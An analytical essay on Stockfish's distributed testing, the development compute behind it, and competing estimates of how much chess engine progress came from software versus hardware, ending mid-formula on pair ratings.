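Since 2013 the Stockfish developers have tested their ideas on Fishtest, a system that distributes games to volunteers' computers. Chess Programming Wiki lists 2,226 testers and 363 developers in July 2024, about twice as many as in June 2018. The system can now run tests on tens of thousands of processor cores, according to the Stockfish 16 announcement.

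Stockfish's *Creating my first test* describes how developers test changes to the program. A developer submits one idea at a time, and the new version plays the current one in games of 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move. A version that passes plays again at 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. A human maintainer then decides whether to accept the change.

Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses as the games come in, so the number of games is not fixed in advance. In the short games, the hypotheses are that the change gains 0 points and that it gains 2. Fishtest calculates how likely the results would be under each, divides the second probability by the first and takes the natural logarithm. The change passes when this number reaches 2.94 and fails when it reaches −2.94. Because e^2.94 is about 19, the results must be about 19 times as likely under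 one hypothesis as under the other, and a worthless change has about a 5% chance of passing. For the long games, Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* gives stricter hypotheses, with gains of 0.5 and 2.5 points.

Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that Fishtest analyses results in pairs of games, which takes account of openings that favour one side and greatly reduces the number of games needed. Fishtest also states the limits in "normalized Elo", so that test length does not depend on the openings or the share of draws. In a May 2026 test shown in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026), 2.95 normalized points corresponded to 1.5 ordinary ones, so the developers are in effect looking for gains of about one ordinary Elo point.

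The same test shows how many games this takes. After 55,742 games, the 95% margin was 1.5 Elo points, which means a standard error of 0.77. To detect a true gain of 2 points 95% of the time, with a 5% risk of accepting a useless change, the standard error must be 2 / 3.29 = 0.61. The number of games is therefore

55,742 × (0.77 / 0.61)² ≈ 90,000

The sequential method usually stops sooner, but the change in the May 2026 test needed 78,172 games to pass its first stage and 44,360 to pass its second, all of them very long games. In short games the change appeared to weaken the engine by 1.5 points, though the margin of error was just as large. If that loss is real, the developers adapted the engine to its hardware in a single step by accepting a change that helps only when the engine has plenty of compute.

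Ajedrecista and Michel, in *SPRT and narrowing of (elo1 - elo0) difference*, worked out that a test needs about four times as many games to detect a difference half as large. Earlier programmers therefore could not detect small gains. Ciarrochi (2006), in *table for detecting significant difference between two engines*, calculated that an engine needs 52.2% of the points from 1,000 games, a lead of 15 Elo points, before one can conclude that it is probably better. Large gains take far fewer games to detect. By the calculation above, a gain of 10 points needs only about 3,600 games, and a weak program has more large gains left to find than a strong one.

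### How people train a network

To train an NNUE network, programmers collect positions, have an engine score each one, and adjust the weights until the network's output comes close to the scores. Stockfish's *introducing nnue evaluation* says that the first networks were trained on millions of positions scored by a search of moderate depth. The network learns to estimate in one step roughly what a search would have found. Stockfish's training software uses a graphics card to adjust the weights, and its instructions include a script that has the resulting networks play games to find the best one.

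To choose training positions, Tan and Medina took 44,000 games by Chinese chess masters and 30,000 between engines, tried every legal move in each position, and kept only quiet positions. They removed any position with a check, and any where a quiescence search changed the score by more than 0.6 pawns or a normal search changed it by more than 0.7. Without this filter, the network played much worse and sometimes gave pieces away for nothing. Their first evaluation was a table of values for each piece on each square, and the network they trained from it was about 100 Elo points stronger than the table.

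Stockfish's networks are now trained on far more positions than they once were. At one stage, its developers got their best networks from 16 billion positions scored at depth nine. According to the Stockfish project, version 18 used over 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, and version 19, released in September 2026, used hundreds of billions, all scored by a strong Leela network. Today's Stockfish therefore also depends on the graphics cards used to develop Leela.

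At the other extreme, *sable chess net* describes a network small enough to fit in a processor's fastest cache. Its training set had 3.4 million positions, each scored by a search of about 6,000 nodes.

### Development compute in 1990s terms

By November 2026, Fishtest had used more than 20,900 years of processor time and played over 10.3 billion games. The minimum expected speed of a Fishtest core is 540,000 nodes per second. An old version such as Stockfish 6, which visits nodes about three times as fast, would search about 1.5 million nodes per second on the same core and about 16,600 on a 200 MHz Pentium. A core at the minimum speed therefore does as much work in one year as the Pentium would in about 90. Most cores are faster than the minimum, so 90 is a cautious estimate.

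| Task | Time on one 200 MHz Pentium |
|---|---|
| Score 3.4 million positions with 6,000 nodes each | 2 weeks |
| Detect a gain of 2 Elo points in 10-second games | 8 years |
| Score 16 billion positions at depth nine | nearly 500 years |
| Play all of Fishtest's games up to November 2026 | nearly 2 million years |

The figures for scoring positions assume 16,600 nodes per second and about 16,000 nodes for a search to depth nine. They don't include adjusting the weights.

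Deep Blue was equivalent to about 21,000 such Pentiums in instructions per second. Even if its special chips could have run another program, it would have needed about 90 years to match Fishtest's total.

The program in hippke's experiment, Stockfish 8, took much less computing to develop. It came out in 2016, when Fishtest was less than four years old and had far fewer volunteers. If it used a twentieth of Fishtest's total computing, that is still nearly 100,000 Pentium-years, or 10,000 computers running for ten years. No chess company had nearly that much computing power, but people bought tens of millions of PCs a year in the late 1990s, and in 1999 SETI@home began using volunteers' computers to search for signals from extraterrestrials. A similar project for chess was perhaps possible by the end of the decade, but hardly before.

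This kind of testing requires fast games. If a programmer in 1997 had tested at tournament speed, each 60-move game would have taken six hours, and the 90,000 games needed to detect a gain of 2 points would have taken one computer about 60 years.

### Which part of the overhang people could have used

hippke measured an overhang in playing compute, which assumes that somebody hands the owner of the old computer a finished program. Whether people in 1997 could have produced such a program themselves depends on development compute as well, and on ideas that nobody had yet had.

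Some of the improvement needed little development compute. A programmer can try late move reductions in an afternoon, and a change that adds 50 points can be detected within a few hundred games. Earlier programmers lacked the idea, or the chance to read someone else's code. De Man credits part of the progress since 2005 to Fruit's author, who published the program's source code.

A small neural network may also have been possible. A home PC would have scored enough positions in two weeks to train a network like sable's. A 1990s program would have given poorer scores than a modern one, but Tan and Medina's result suggests that even a crude evaluation is good enough to begin with. The network would have had to run without good vector instructions, so it isn't clear that it would have made the program stronger.

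Nobody could have found most of Stockfish's many one- and two-point gains with the computers available to a chess programmer in the 1990s, although those computers could have run the finished program. In *The future of computer chess*, John Kominek compares the Stockfish team's resources to a supercomputer cluster and points out that the team uses them to build a program for laptops and phones. He thinks hardware and software each make the other's progress possible, and doubts that anyone can fully separate the two.

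The overhang that people could have used was therefore smaller than the factor of 190 to 850 estimated for Stockfish 8 at Kasparov's level. Nobody knows how much smaller, because nobody has tried to develop a chess engine with modern knowledge but only a 1990s testing budget. Even that experiment would overstate what people could have done at the time, since modern programmers already know which ideas work.

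## Dividing the credit between hardware and software

Estimates of how much of the progress in chess programs came from software rather than hardware range from 12% to 70%. They cover different years and programs, and not all of them define software's share in the same way. Some also contain calculation mistakes.

In most of the estimates, the researcher first counts how many times computing power doubled, multiplies by the Elo points that a doubling is worth, and calls the result the hardware contribution. The researcher then credits software with either the rest of the total improvement or whatever a new program gains over an old one on the same machine.

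### What a doubling was worth before 2010

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that the best programs had gained about 50 Elo points per year for four decades. She concluded that hardware could account for roughly half of this gain, but described the estimates as very noisy. Hernandez and Brown (2020) explain in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that her method credits software with everything that faster hardware does not account for. Any error in the estimated Elo gain from doubling hardware speed therefore also changes software's share.

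Grace had several values to choose from. David Levy and Monty Newborn had estimated that a program needs six times the speed to search one ply deeper, and Belle had gained about 200 points per ply until it reached a rating of 2,000. A factor of six is 2.6 doublings, so each doubling would add 77 points. If computing power doubled every 18 months, hardware alone would have accounted for the whole improvement of 51 points per year. Levy and Newborn did find that the best programs gained 200 points for every extra ply between 1978 and 1989. Grace thought it implausible that there had been almost no software progress in those years, as this would imply, because Rybka 4.1 rated about 200 points above Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006, on equivalent hardware.

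Ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association gave a much lower value for each doubling of speed. In 2008 the association moved its tests to a computer with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and ratings rose by an average of 120 points. Grace estimated that most of this came from the extra cores and the new operating system, and only 0 to 30 points from the doubled speed. Forum users had calculated 35 points per doubling from earlier Swedish ratings. Nerici (2003), in *SSDF figures suggest 35 Elo per doubling of speed*, thought self-play might explain why Ken Thompson's experiments with Belle had given a higher figure.

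If hardware speed doubles every 18 months and the total gain is 50 points per year, hardware accounts for 47% of the gain at 35 points per doubling, and for 80% at 60 points, a value Grace calls forum folklore. The estimate that hardware contributed about half therefore depends on a value near the low end of the range.

### Hyatt's Crafty and its critics

Robert Hyatt compared two versions of his own program, Crafty, in 2010. VandeWettering (2014), in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, describes the result. On the same hardware, Crafty 23.4 rated 360 points above Crafty 10.18, the version of 1995. Computers had meanwhile become about 1,000 times as fast, which is ten doublings, and Hyatt's experiments suggested that Crafty gained 80 points from each. Hardware therefore added 800 points, and software's share was

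360 / (360 + 800) = 31%

Hyatt doubted that Crafty had improved by more than 1,100 points in 15 years, but he expected the ratio of hardware gains to software gains to hold. It would hold only if both figures were too high by the same proportion. For example, if software did add 360 points but hardware added only 600, software's share would be 38%.

Hyatt had already argued for hardware in *Hardware vs Software*, a forum thread from 2008. Uri Blass objected that tests of Crafty could only show how Crafty had changed. He pointed to Rybka 3, which had played on a single 1.2 GHz core against Deep Shredder 11 and Zappa Mexico II, each running on four 2.4 GHz cores. Rybka beat Deep Shredder by 20 points to 19 and drew 20–20 with Zappa. By clock speed and number of cores, its opponents had eight times as much computing power, and Blass considered both clearly stronger than Fruit, the leading single-processor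 program of 2005. He concluded that software had improved more than tenfold in three years, while hardware had not.

Four cores give a program less than four times the effective speed of one core, because programs that split a search between cores duplicate some of the work. Another user raised this in *Hardware vs Software* against Hyatt's claim that a 2008 computer was 200 times as fast as a 1998 one. The same problem weakens Blass's example, and his tenfold gain is only a rough estimate because each match had about 40 games.

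Hyatt called comparisons between different programs amateurish and asked his opponents to name the techniques responsible. He expected most people to rank null-move pruning first and late move reductions second. In null-move pruning, the engine lets the opponent move twice in a row, and if its own position is still good enough, it stops searching that line. A user called krazyken replied that Hyatt was leaving out every software improvement that wasn't a named technique. Blass's choice of the best program of each year seems right for measuring what chess programmers achieved as a group, while Hyatt's comparison measures what one programmer achieved. But the best program of a year may be exceptional, and a contributor to *Hardware vs Software* admitted that software's recent lead was perhaps mostly due to Rybka.

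A third approach in the thread used the number of moves a program effectively considers at each ply, which one user said had fallen from 4 in the early 1990s to 2 in 2008. At 20 plies, that reduces the search by a factor of 4^20 / 2^20, or about a million. Blass agreed that software had contributed more than hardware but rejected the calculation, because a program that skips more moves plays worse at the same depth.

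Another participant, Don, bet that a programmer who took modern knowledge back in time could gain no more than people would get by waiting a couple of years for faster computers. Later evidence suggests he would have lost. Stockfish 8 played as well as the 1995 champion with about a fiftieth of the compute, which is equivalent to 5.6 doublings of computing power, or more than eight years of waiting at 18 months per doubling. But no programmer could have remembered all of Stockfish 8's small improvements.

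Tom Adamczewski's *The relative importance of hardware and software progress* (2022) gives an answer close to Hyatt's. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), he looked at how chess engines improved at a fixed clock speed and found hardware roughly twice as important as software, which gives software about a third of the credit. Later in their paper, Erdil and Besiroglu group his study with work on other problems and say hardware is only slightly more important in general.

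Newer processors do more in each clock cycle, so processors with the same clock speed can differ somewhat in computing power. If some of the ratings at a given clock speed came from newer processors, the comparison would count part of the hardware progress as software progress, and hardware's true share would be more than two-thirds.

### Why explained variance is not a share of the credit

Thompson and colleagues used a different method. They collected ratings and search speeds for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and fitted a straight line to 31 of them:

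Elo = 1,078 + 242 × log10(compute)

A tenfold increase in compute is associated with a rating 242 points higher, or 73 points per doubling. The fitted line has an R² of 0.88, so differences in compute account for 88% of the variation in the ratings. Thompson and colleagues attribute the other 12% to other factors, such as algorithmic improvements that do not depend on computing power.

R² measures how closely the points follow the line, so the 12% is not software's share of the progress. The points would follow the line just as closely if software had produced half the progress at a steady pace. Later programs had both better software and faster computers, so in a regression on compute alone, the estimated effect of compute includes the effect of software.

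Suppose that a rating really depends on compute C and on the year t, which stands for the quality of the software:

Elo = a + h × log10(C) + s × t

Here h is the gain from tenfold compute and s is the gain from a year of software progress. In the data, compute grew by 38% per year, which adds 0.14 to log10(C). If this growth were perfectly steady, the year could be worked out from the compute, and a regression that leaves out the year would find a slope of

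h + s / 0.14

| True gain from tenfold compute | True software gain per year | Slope that the regression finds |
|---|---|---|
| 242 | 0 | 242 |
| 121 | 17 | 242 |
| 0 | 34 | 242 |

Hardware deserves all the credit in the first row, half in the second and none in the third, yet the regression gives the same line for all three, and R² would also be the same.

Thompson and colleagues used compute as the only explanatory variable in their chess regression and did not control for the year. They did remove the time trend from their data on oil drilling, because finding oil gets harder as companies exhaust the easier areas.

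By their own figures, the year accounts for 88% of the variation in compute, and compute accounts for 88% of the variation in ratings. If both figures held for the same set of programs, the year alone would account for at least 58% of the variation in ratings. Adding that to compute's 88% gives at least 146%, so these percentages could not be shares of credit.

Adding the year to the regression would help, but it would make the estimate less precise. Because compute and the year are closely related, the standard error of the compute slope would roughly triple, from 16 points to about 46, unless the year also improved the fit. The real growth in compute was uneven enough to separate the two, but only roughly. The year would also be a crude measure of software quality.

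Thompson and colleagues defend their causal language by pointing out that experiments in these fields have shown that more compute improves results, and that the systems' owners spent large sums on compute. They note that chess after 1997 may be an exception to the spending argument, because people then began using cheaper computers. Both arguments are good evidence that compute helps, but they don't establish how much of the historical improvement came from it.

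The historical line could stay straight only because programmers kept writing programs that made better use of faster hardware. Its slope resembles what a single program gains from a doubling of compute at ordinary speeds, but a single program doesn't keep gaining at that rate. Compute in this data grew by a factor of about 10^8, or 27 doublings, and the curve of the 1995 champion flattens well before it reaches the strength of 2015. Thompson and colleagues partly concede the role of software in their conclusion, where they credit computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

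A smaller problem is that they measure compute in positions per second, which depends on the program as well as the machine. So if a programmer makes a program faster on the same computer, the speedup appears in the data as a hardware improvement.

### Stockfish from 2013 to 2021

hippke made a first estimate in the comments on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, originally giving compute 70% and software 30%, and then correcting this to the reverse after a reader asked. Over about eight years, Stockfish had gained 700 points at constant compute. hippke also wrote that computers had become about 400 times as powerful, that a doubling was worth about 70 points, and that hardware had therefore added 375.

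These numbers are inconsistent. A factor of 400 is 8.6 doublings, which at 70 points each are worth 605 points. The 375 points correspond to 5.4 doublings, or a factor of about 40, which is almost exactly what eight years would bring at 18 months per doubling. hippke probably wrote 400 instead of 40. A few days later, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke compared a good desktop processor from 2013 with another from 2021. Stockfish searched 10 million nodes per second on the first and 78 million on the second, a factor of only about 8.

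| Hardware growth in eight years | Doublings | Elo from hardware | Software's share if software adds 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400-fold | 8.6 | 605 | 54% |
| 40-fold | 5.3 | 373 | 65% |
| 8-fold | 3 | 210 | 77% |

The 700 points come from matches between versions of Stockfish. Such matches exaggerate the gain, so all three shares are probably too high. hippke also applied the estimate to the previous 25 years, although the 700 points cover only eight years, when Stockfish improved unusually fast.

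The matches between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 give better data. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, while hardware improved 8-fold over the same period. Factors of this kind multiply, so the natural way to compare them is to count doublings:

hardware: log2(8) = 3 doublings

software: log2(32) = 5 doublings

Software therefore accounts for 5 of the 8 doublings, or 62.5%. This share is not very sensitive to error in the match result. With a software factor of 20 instead of 32, it would be 59%, and with a factor of 50 it would be 65%. If the factor doubled in longer games, software would account for 6 of 9 doublings, or 67%.

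For Elo, hippke used a different calculation, dividing the 189 points that Stockfish 3 gained from the faster hardware by the gap between the two versions, which was 379 points on the CCRL list and 631 in the developers' own tests. The results were 50% and 30%, so hippke credited hardware with 30 to 50% of the progress and software with the rest.

But those gaps are between two versions on the same hardware. They measure what software added, not the total improvement, which also includes the gain from faster computers. With hardware added to the total, the shares are

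379 / (379 + 189) = 67%

631 / (631 + 189) = 77%

hippke's own data therefore give software more credit than hippke did.

One can also convert the rating gap into doublings without playing the match. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to measure how much research effort produces, does this for Stockfish with the formula

efficiency factor = exp(rating gain / 142.987)

This amounts to 99 points per doubling at every level of strength. A 379-point gap converts to a factor of 14, and a 631-point gap to a factor of 83. hippke measured a factor of 32, which lies between them. Compared with three doublings of hardware, the two converted factors give software 56% or 68% of the credit. The formula is convenient for tracking hundreds of small changes, but its fixed constant can't reflect how the gain from a doubling shrinks as an engine gets stronger.

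### Which improvement comes first

Adding 379 and 189 assumes that faster hardware helps both versions of Stockfish equally, which it probably doesn't. When Stockfish 14 played copies of itself, three doublings of thinking time, from one to eight seconds per move, gained it only 88 points. If version 13 gains the same amount, the ratings relative to the starting point are those in the table below. The 379 is in the 2013 column because CCRL's reference processor is the one hippke chose for that year.

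| | Computer of 2013 | Computer of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 | 0 | 189 |
| Stockfish 13 | 379 | 467 |

The total improvement is 467 points whether you buy the new computer first or install the new program first.

| Order | Hardware adds | Software adds | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware first | 189 | 278 | 60% |
| Software first | 88 | 379 | 81% |
| Average of both | 138.5 | 328.5 | 70% |

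Each improvement gets more credit when it is added first. By the time the second is added, the engine is already strong and draws many of its games, which leaves less room to raise its rating. The exact numbers are only illustrative. With openings that produce fewer draws, Stockfish 13 might gain more than 88 points from the new computer, and the shares would then depend less on the order.

Erdil and Besiroglu faced the same problem when they divided the progress in image recognition between algorithms, compute and data. They used Shapley values, which give each factor its average contribution over all possible orders. With two factors, that is the average in the last row. This rule is fair when there is no reason to prefer one order, and it suits the history of chess reasonably well, since programs and computers both improved gradually and neither came first.

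When gains are measured in compute instead of Elo, hardware and software strengthen each other, because techniques that slow the growth of the search tree are worth more doublings of compute on a faster machine. In *Hardware vs Software*, Don asked whether to credit such techniques to hardware or to software, and michiguel answered "Neither!" and called the gain a synergistic effect. Because the gain needs both, no division can settle how much credit belongs to each. An averaging rule splits it evenly, while Christiano's two matches would measure it separately as adaptation to hardware.

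### Why the periods disagree

The choice of years explains much of the difference between Hyatt's 31% and the 67% from simply adding up the Stockfish gains. Dividing both sets of gains by the number of years gives:

| Comparison | Years | Hardware, Elo per year | Software, Elo per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty | 1995–2010 | 53 | 24 |
| Stockfish | 2013–2021 | 24 | 47 |

Computing power doubled every 18 months in Hyatt's period, but every 32 months between hippke's two processors. If hardware had kept up the earlier pace until 2021, Stockfish 3 would have gained about 336 points from it, at 63 points per doubling, and software's share would have been 53% instead of 67%. The slower growth of hardware explains over a third of the difference between Hyatt's and hippke's software shares. The rest comes mainly from faster software progress, some of which may reflect the choice of program, since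 Stockfish had far more testers and contributors than Crafty.

### The question each method answers

The estimates conflict less once each has its own question.

| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Grace's remainder | How much of the rise in ratings is left after subtracting an assumed gain from faster computers? |
| Hyatt's two versions of Crafty | How does one programmer's progress compare with the gain from 15 years of faster computers? |
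| Adamczewski's fixed clock speed | How much did engines improve when clock speed did not? |
| Thompson's regression | How well does a program's search speed predict its rating, whatever the cause? |
| Counting doublings | How much faster a computer would the old program need, compared with how much faster computers became? |
| Gains in Elo | How many rating points does each improvement add, in a given order? |

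Counting doublings is probably the most useful of these measures for deciding whether to invest in programmers or computers. It expresses software progress in terms of computing power, which a buyer can price, and it depends less on draws and the choice of opponents than Elo does. But the buyer still has to choose a playing strength, and that choice can completely change the answer.

Erdil and Besiroglu describe how the credit given to software depends on the difficulty of the target. An old method can reach an easy target with modestly more compute, so software seems to have contributed little, but it may need enormously more to reach a hard target, so software seems to have contributed almost everything. In their model of image recognition, better algorithms halve the compute needed in about eight months at 60% accuracy and in less than one month at 88%.

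Christiano drew the same conclusion from hippke's comparison of Stockfish 8 with the champion of 1995. Measured at 1995 playing strength, software improved by a factor of 50, or 5.6 doublings, and hardware by a factor of far more than 1,000, or over ten doublings. Software's share is therefore at most 36%, and hardware clearly contributed more. Measured at 2015 strength, software matters far more, because faster computers alone would not have brought the old program to that strength.

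## Testing whether software progress was a single jump or a continuing trend

An overhang factor compares two engines, often many years apart, and gives no information about the years between them. The same factor could result from one excellent idea, after which the compute needed for a given playing strength stopped falling, or from a series of releases that each lowered it a little further. If there was a single jump, today's engines may already be close to the best that today's computers can do. If there is a continuing trend, today's computers probably have an overhang of their own.

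To compare pairs of engines from different periods, one can convert each factor into an efficiency doubling time, the time in which software progress halves the compute needed for a fixed playing strength:

efficiency doubling time = years between the engines / log2(overhang factor)

Fritz won the computer chess championship in 1995, and Stockfish 8, which came out 21 years later, could have won it with about a fiftieth of the compute Fritz used. The compute needed therefore halved log2(50) = 5.64 times, or once every 3.7 years on average.

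| Old engine | New engine | Years apart | Overhang factor | Halvings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz, 1995 | Stockfish 8, 2016 | 21 | 50 | 5.6 | 3.7 years |
| Stockfish 3, 2013 | Stockfish 13, 2021 | 8 | 32 | 5 | 1.6 years |
| Fruit 2.1, 2005 | Stockfish, April 2020 | 15 | over 1,000 | over 10 | under 1.5 years |
| Houdini 6, 2017 | Stockfish 17, 2024 | 7 | 100 | 6.6 | about 1 year |

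The Fruit figure is only a limit because Fruit lost the match, but the score can be used to estimate the actual value. Zhukov posted the result in the thread *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move* (2020). Stockfish won 52 games, drew 37 and lost 11, a lead of 151 points, although Fruit used 1,119 times as much time. If Fruit gained 50 to 80 points per doubling of time at that speed, it needed another two or three doublings to match Stockfish. It would then have used roughly 4,000 to 9,000 times as much time as Stockfish, which implies a doubling time of about 1.2 years for software progress.

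Houdini 6 is a fair starting point for 2017 because it was at least as strong as the best Stockfish of the time. In *Houdini 6 has been released*, a tester reports two 400-game matches in which Houdini beat a Stockfish version of 17 September 2017 by 208.5 to 191.5 and 209 to 191. The doubling time of about one year depends on the stated odds of 100 to 1, which the game records support. At 20 to 1, it would be 1.6 years. Stockfish 17 also won its 50 games against Houdini, so the true factor is probably above 100. For Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, the estimated factor of 450 gives a doubling time of just under a year.

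Taken at face value, these figures show software progress becoming three or four times as fast since the 1990s.

### Why the acceleration may not be real

The engines in the table played each other at very different strengths and speeds, and those differences alone can change a doubling time by this much. For Stockfish 14 and 17, the developers' page *Useful data* gives a factor of about 6 in 10-second games and 16 in 60-second games. The versions are 3.2 years apart, so the doubling time is 1.2 years in the shorter games and 0.8 years in the longer ones.

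The playing strength at which programs are compared has an even larger effect. Stockfish 8's advantage over Shredder 9 was a factor of 190 to 850 at Kasparov's level, but its advantage over the much older Fritz was only a factor of 50, probably because the Fritz comparison used the weaker playing level of 1995.

A later experiment with Rebel 6 shows the same effect in a single pair of engines. In the comments on *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke reports that Rebel needed 16 million nodes per move to match Stockfish 13 at 20,000, or 800 times as many. The engines are about 25 years apart, so efficiency doubled every 2.6 years on average. hippke then gave both engines around 17.5 million nodes per move. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none, which put it 941 Elo points behind.

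From these results, hippke calculated that Rebel gained only 274 points from a computer about 200 times as fast as its original Pentium. That is 36 points per doubling in speed. At that rate, Rebel would need another 26 doublings to catch up, and the efficiency doubling time would be about one year. This extrapolation is crude because the 274 points come from subtracting ratings on different lists, and Rebel might stop improving long before it caught up. Even so, comparing the same two programs gives an efficiency doubling time of 2.6 years at one strength and a year or less at a higher one.

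A real acceleration should also appear when strength is held fixed. At Kasparov's level, the Shredder comparison gives a doubling time of 1.1 to 1.5 years between 2005 and 2016. Stockfish 17.1, released more than eight years after Stockfish 8, needed between half and an eighth of Stockfish 8's time to play at that level, which implies a doubling time of roughly 3 to 8 years. These estimates come from different experiments with different rating anchors, but they suggest that progress slowed at human championship strength while it was very fast at higher strengths.

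### Rybka in 2008

A single jump should be visible in the history of the best programs. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for one in the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings from 1984 to 2018. It fitted a straight line to the best rating at the end of each year and measured any sudden rise in years of normal progress. It found no jump of ten years or more. The largest it singled out was a four-year jump in 2008, when Rybka 3 replaced Rybka 2.3.1 as the top program.

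hippke suspected that this jump was an artefact of the Swedish list, since similar lists did not have it. The association's change of computer in the same year, which raised the average rating by 120 points, is a good reason for suspicion. But Katja Grace, whose account AI Impacts quotes, found that two other lists, CCRL and CEGT, also had large jumps at around that time, although they had not changed their hardware.

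The new computer and Rybka probably both contributed. At the long-run rate of about 50 points per year, four years of progress adds about 200 points. If the new computer accounts for 120 of those, Rybka accounts for the other 80, which is less than two years of progress at that rate.

In *The New Chess World Champion*, Regan credits part of Rybka's leap to Larry Kaufman, who tuned its evaluation by testing changes in games. Other programmers did the same, and the method kept producing gains after Rybka had fallen behind. Some years later, in *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*, Laskos wrote that perhaps only Rybka's rise from version 1 to version 3 matched the pace of Stockfish's improvement since its developers started their shared testing system. Komodo and Houdini had improved almost as fast, he wrote, and he mentioned the better testing tools of the preceding five years.

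However, the Swedish ratings are weaker evidence about software than they look. The association changed its test computers several times, so the rating trend reflects faster hardware as well as better programs. A jump equal to ten years of progress would be about 500 points, so the absence of one rules out only a very large jump.

### NNUE in 2020

The other candidate is NNUE, which Stockfish adopted on 6 August 2020, according to the Stockfish blog. Marco Meloni's test, *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, isolates the effect of NNUE by switching the network off in Stockfish 13. Below 700 or 800 nodes per move, the classical evaluation was as good as the network and sometimes better. Above that, the network's advantage grew with the size of the search, until it cut the time needed by a factor of eight.

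A factor of eight is three doublings, or three to five years of progress at once if each doubling takes 1 to 1.6 years. But that factor holds only for very large searches, where extra search adds so little strength that Meloni put the gain at equal time at just 50 to 60 Elo points. The test may also slightly overstate the network's benefit, since the developers had already begun to adapt the rest of the program to it.

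*Useful data* reports results for much faster games, played at 5 seconds plus 0.05 seconds per move. The developers played versions 7 to 15 against each other with three sets of openings. Version 12, the first release with NNUE, gained between 174 and 217 points on version 11, while no other release in the series gained as much as 100.

These matches also make it possible to estimate the gain in compute, because each version played with 20% time odds as well. Those odds were worth about 39 points on average for versions 11 and 12 with the first set of openings. A gain of 174 points is therefore equivalent to about 4.5 steps of 20%, and 1.2^4.5 is about 2.3. Doing the same for each release, with all three sets of openings, gives these totals:

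| Stockfish versions | Time between releases | Efficiency gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 11, classical evaluation | 4 years | 3 times | 2.5 years |
| 11 to 12, arrival of NNUE | 7½ months | 2.3 to 2.9 times | about 5 to 6 months |
| 12 to 15, further work on NNUE | 19½ months | 3.4 to 4.1 times | 10 to 11 months |

The calculation assumes that one side had 20% more time than the other. If it had 20% less, all the gains would be larger, but their order would be the same.

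NNUE was a jump by this measure, but progress continued after it. The compute needed fell by a larger factor in the year and a half after version 12 than when NNUE arrived, and it fell nearly three times as fast as it had before NNUE. The network gave the developers something new to improve. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, version 14 had a redesigned network, trained with a new program that ran on graphics cards and billions of positions from the Leela Chess Zero team.

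Meanwhile the search kept improving more gradually. *Useful data* lists how many nodes each version visits to complete a search of a given depth. For 30 plies, the numbers are:

| Stockfish version | Nodes to reach 30 plies, in millions |
|---|---|
| 9 | 208 |
| 10 | 135 |
| 11 | 80 |
| Last classical version, July 2020 | 41 |
| 12, with NNUE | 41 |
| 15 | 18 |
| 17 | 6.3 |
| 18 | 8.0 |

The number of nodes visited roughly halved several times before and after NNUE, but NNUE itself left it unchanged and helped by evaluating positions better. The reductions show that programmers were making steady progress on the search, which the network did not replace. Node counts do not measure strength directly, however, since version 18 visits more nodes than version 17 and plays better.

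### Releases since 2022

Later releases show whether the fast progress after NNUE was temporary. Stockfish's announcements give the gain over an earlier version in Elo and in game pairs. A game pair is two games from the same opening, with each engine playing White once.

| Release | Date | Compared with version | Elo gain, up to | Pairs won for each pair lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | June 2023 | 15 | 50 | up to 12 |
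| Stockfish 16.1 | February 2024 | 16 | 27 | over 2 |
| Stockfish 17 | September 2024 | 16 | 46 | up to 4.5 |
| Stockfish 17.1 | March 2025 | 17 | 20 | nearly 2 |
| Stockfish 18 | January 2026 | 17 | 46 | 4 |
| Stockfish 19 | September 2026 | 18 | 44 | over 3 |

The four full-number releases added at most 186 points in about four and a half years, a slower rate than between versions 12 and 15, when the rise was more than 170 points in less than two years. But a point of Elo at the top now represents a larger saving in compute. In the 60-second games between versions 14 and 17, version 14 gained about 40 points from each doubling of its time. If the same rate applies to newer versions, the 90 points gained in the two years from version 17 to version 19 are equivalent to 2.25 doublings, or still one doubling about every 11 months. The true interval may be somewhat longer, because the announcements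 give the best result for each release.

Independent testers have seen smaller gains. *Stockfish* (2024), an article about the CEDR rating list, puts version 16.1 only 24 points above version 15.1, which came out 14 months earlier. It describes progress until June 2024 as slight, with some setbacks. Many engines on such lists are now so strong that they draw most of their games against each other, which makes improvements hard to see.

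People have predicted the end of this progress before. In the forum thread *future of top engines* (2015), participants argued over whether the best program of 2025 could be 200 points stronger than Stockfish 6 on the same hardware, and one defended the prediction that it would be. On CCRL's list for slower games, Stockfish 17 was already more than 300 points above Stockfish 8, which was stronger than Stockfish 6.

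More recently, Stefan Pohl, who runs his own engine tests, wrote in *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (2025) that he expected Stockfish's progress to stall again after its latest gains. Version 18 came out eight weeks later and probably included those gains, but version 19 then improved on it.

### Whether there is a ceiling

Ratings cannot rise forever if chess is a draw with correct play. Uri Blass wrote in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that doubling an engine's speed used to add about 70 points but now adds almost nothing for the best engines. Estimates of where ratings must stop are not very stable. In Banks's thread *Progress over the last 18 years*, a user called towforce estimated that a player becomes unbeatable at around 4,200, and eleven months later, in *The future of computer chess*, he raised the figure to about 4,500. AI Impacts knows of no particular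 upper bound.

Draws can make a large difference between two engines look small. When Stockfish 17 played version 14 in 60-second games from balanced openings, it won 13,475 pairs of games and lost 131. The other 22,234 pairs were level, so its lead was only 72 Elo points. With openings that favoured one side, the lead was 164 points.

To avoid this problem, the developers use a rating based on the pairs that were not level:

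pair rating = 100 × log10((2a + b) / (2c + d))

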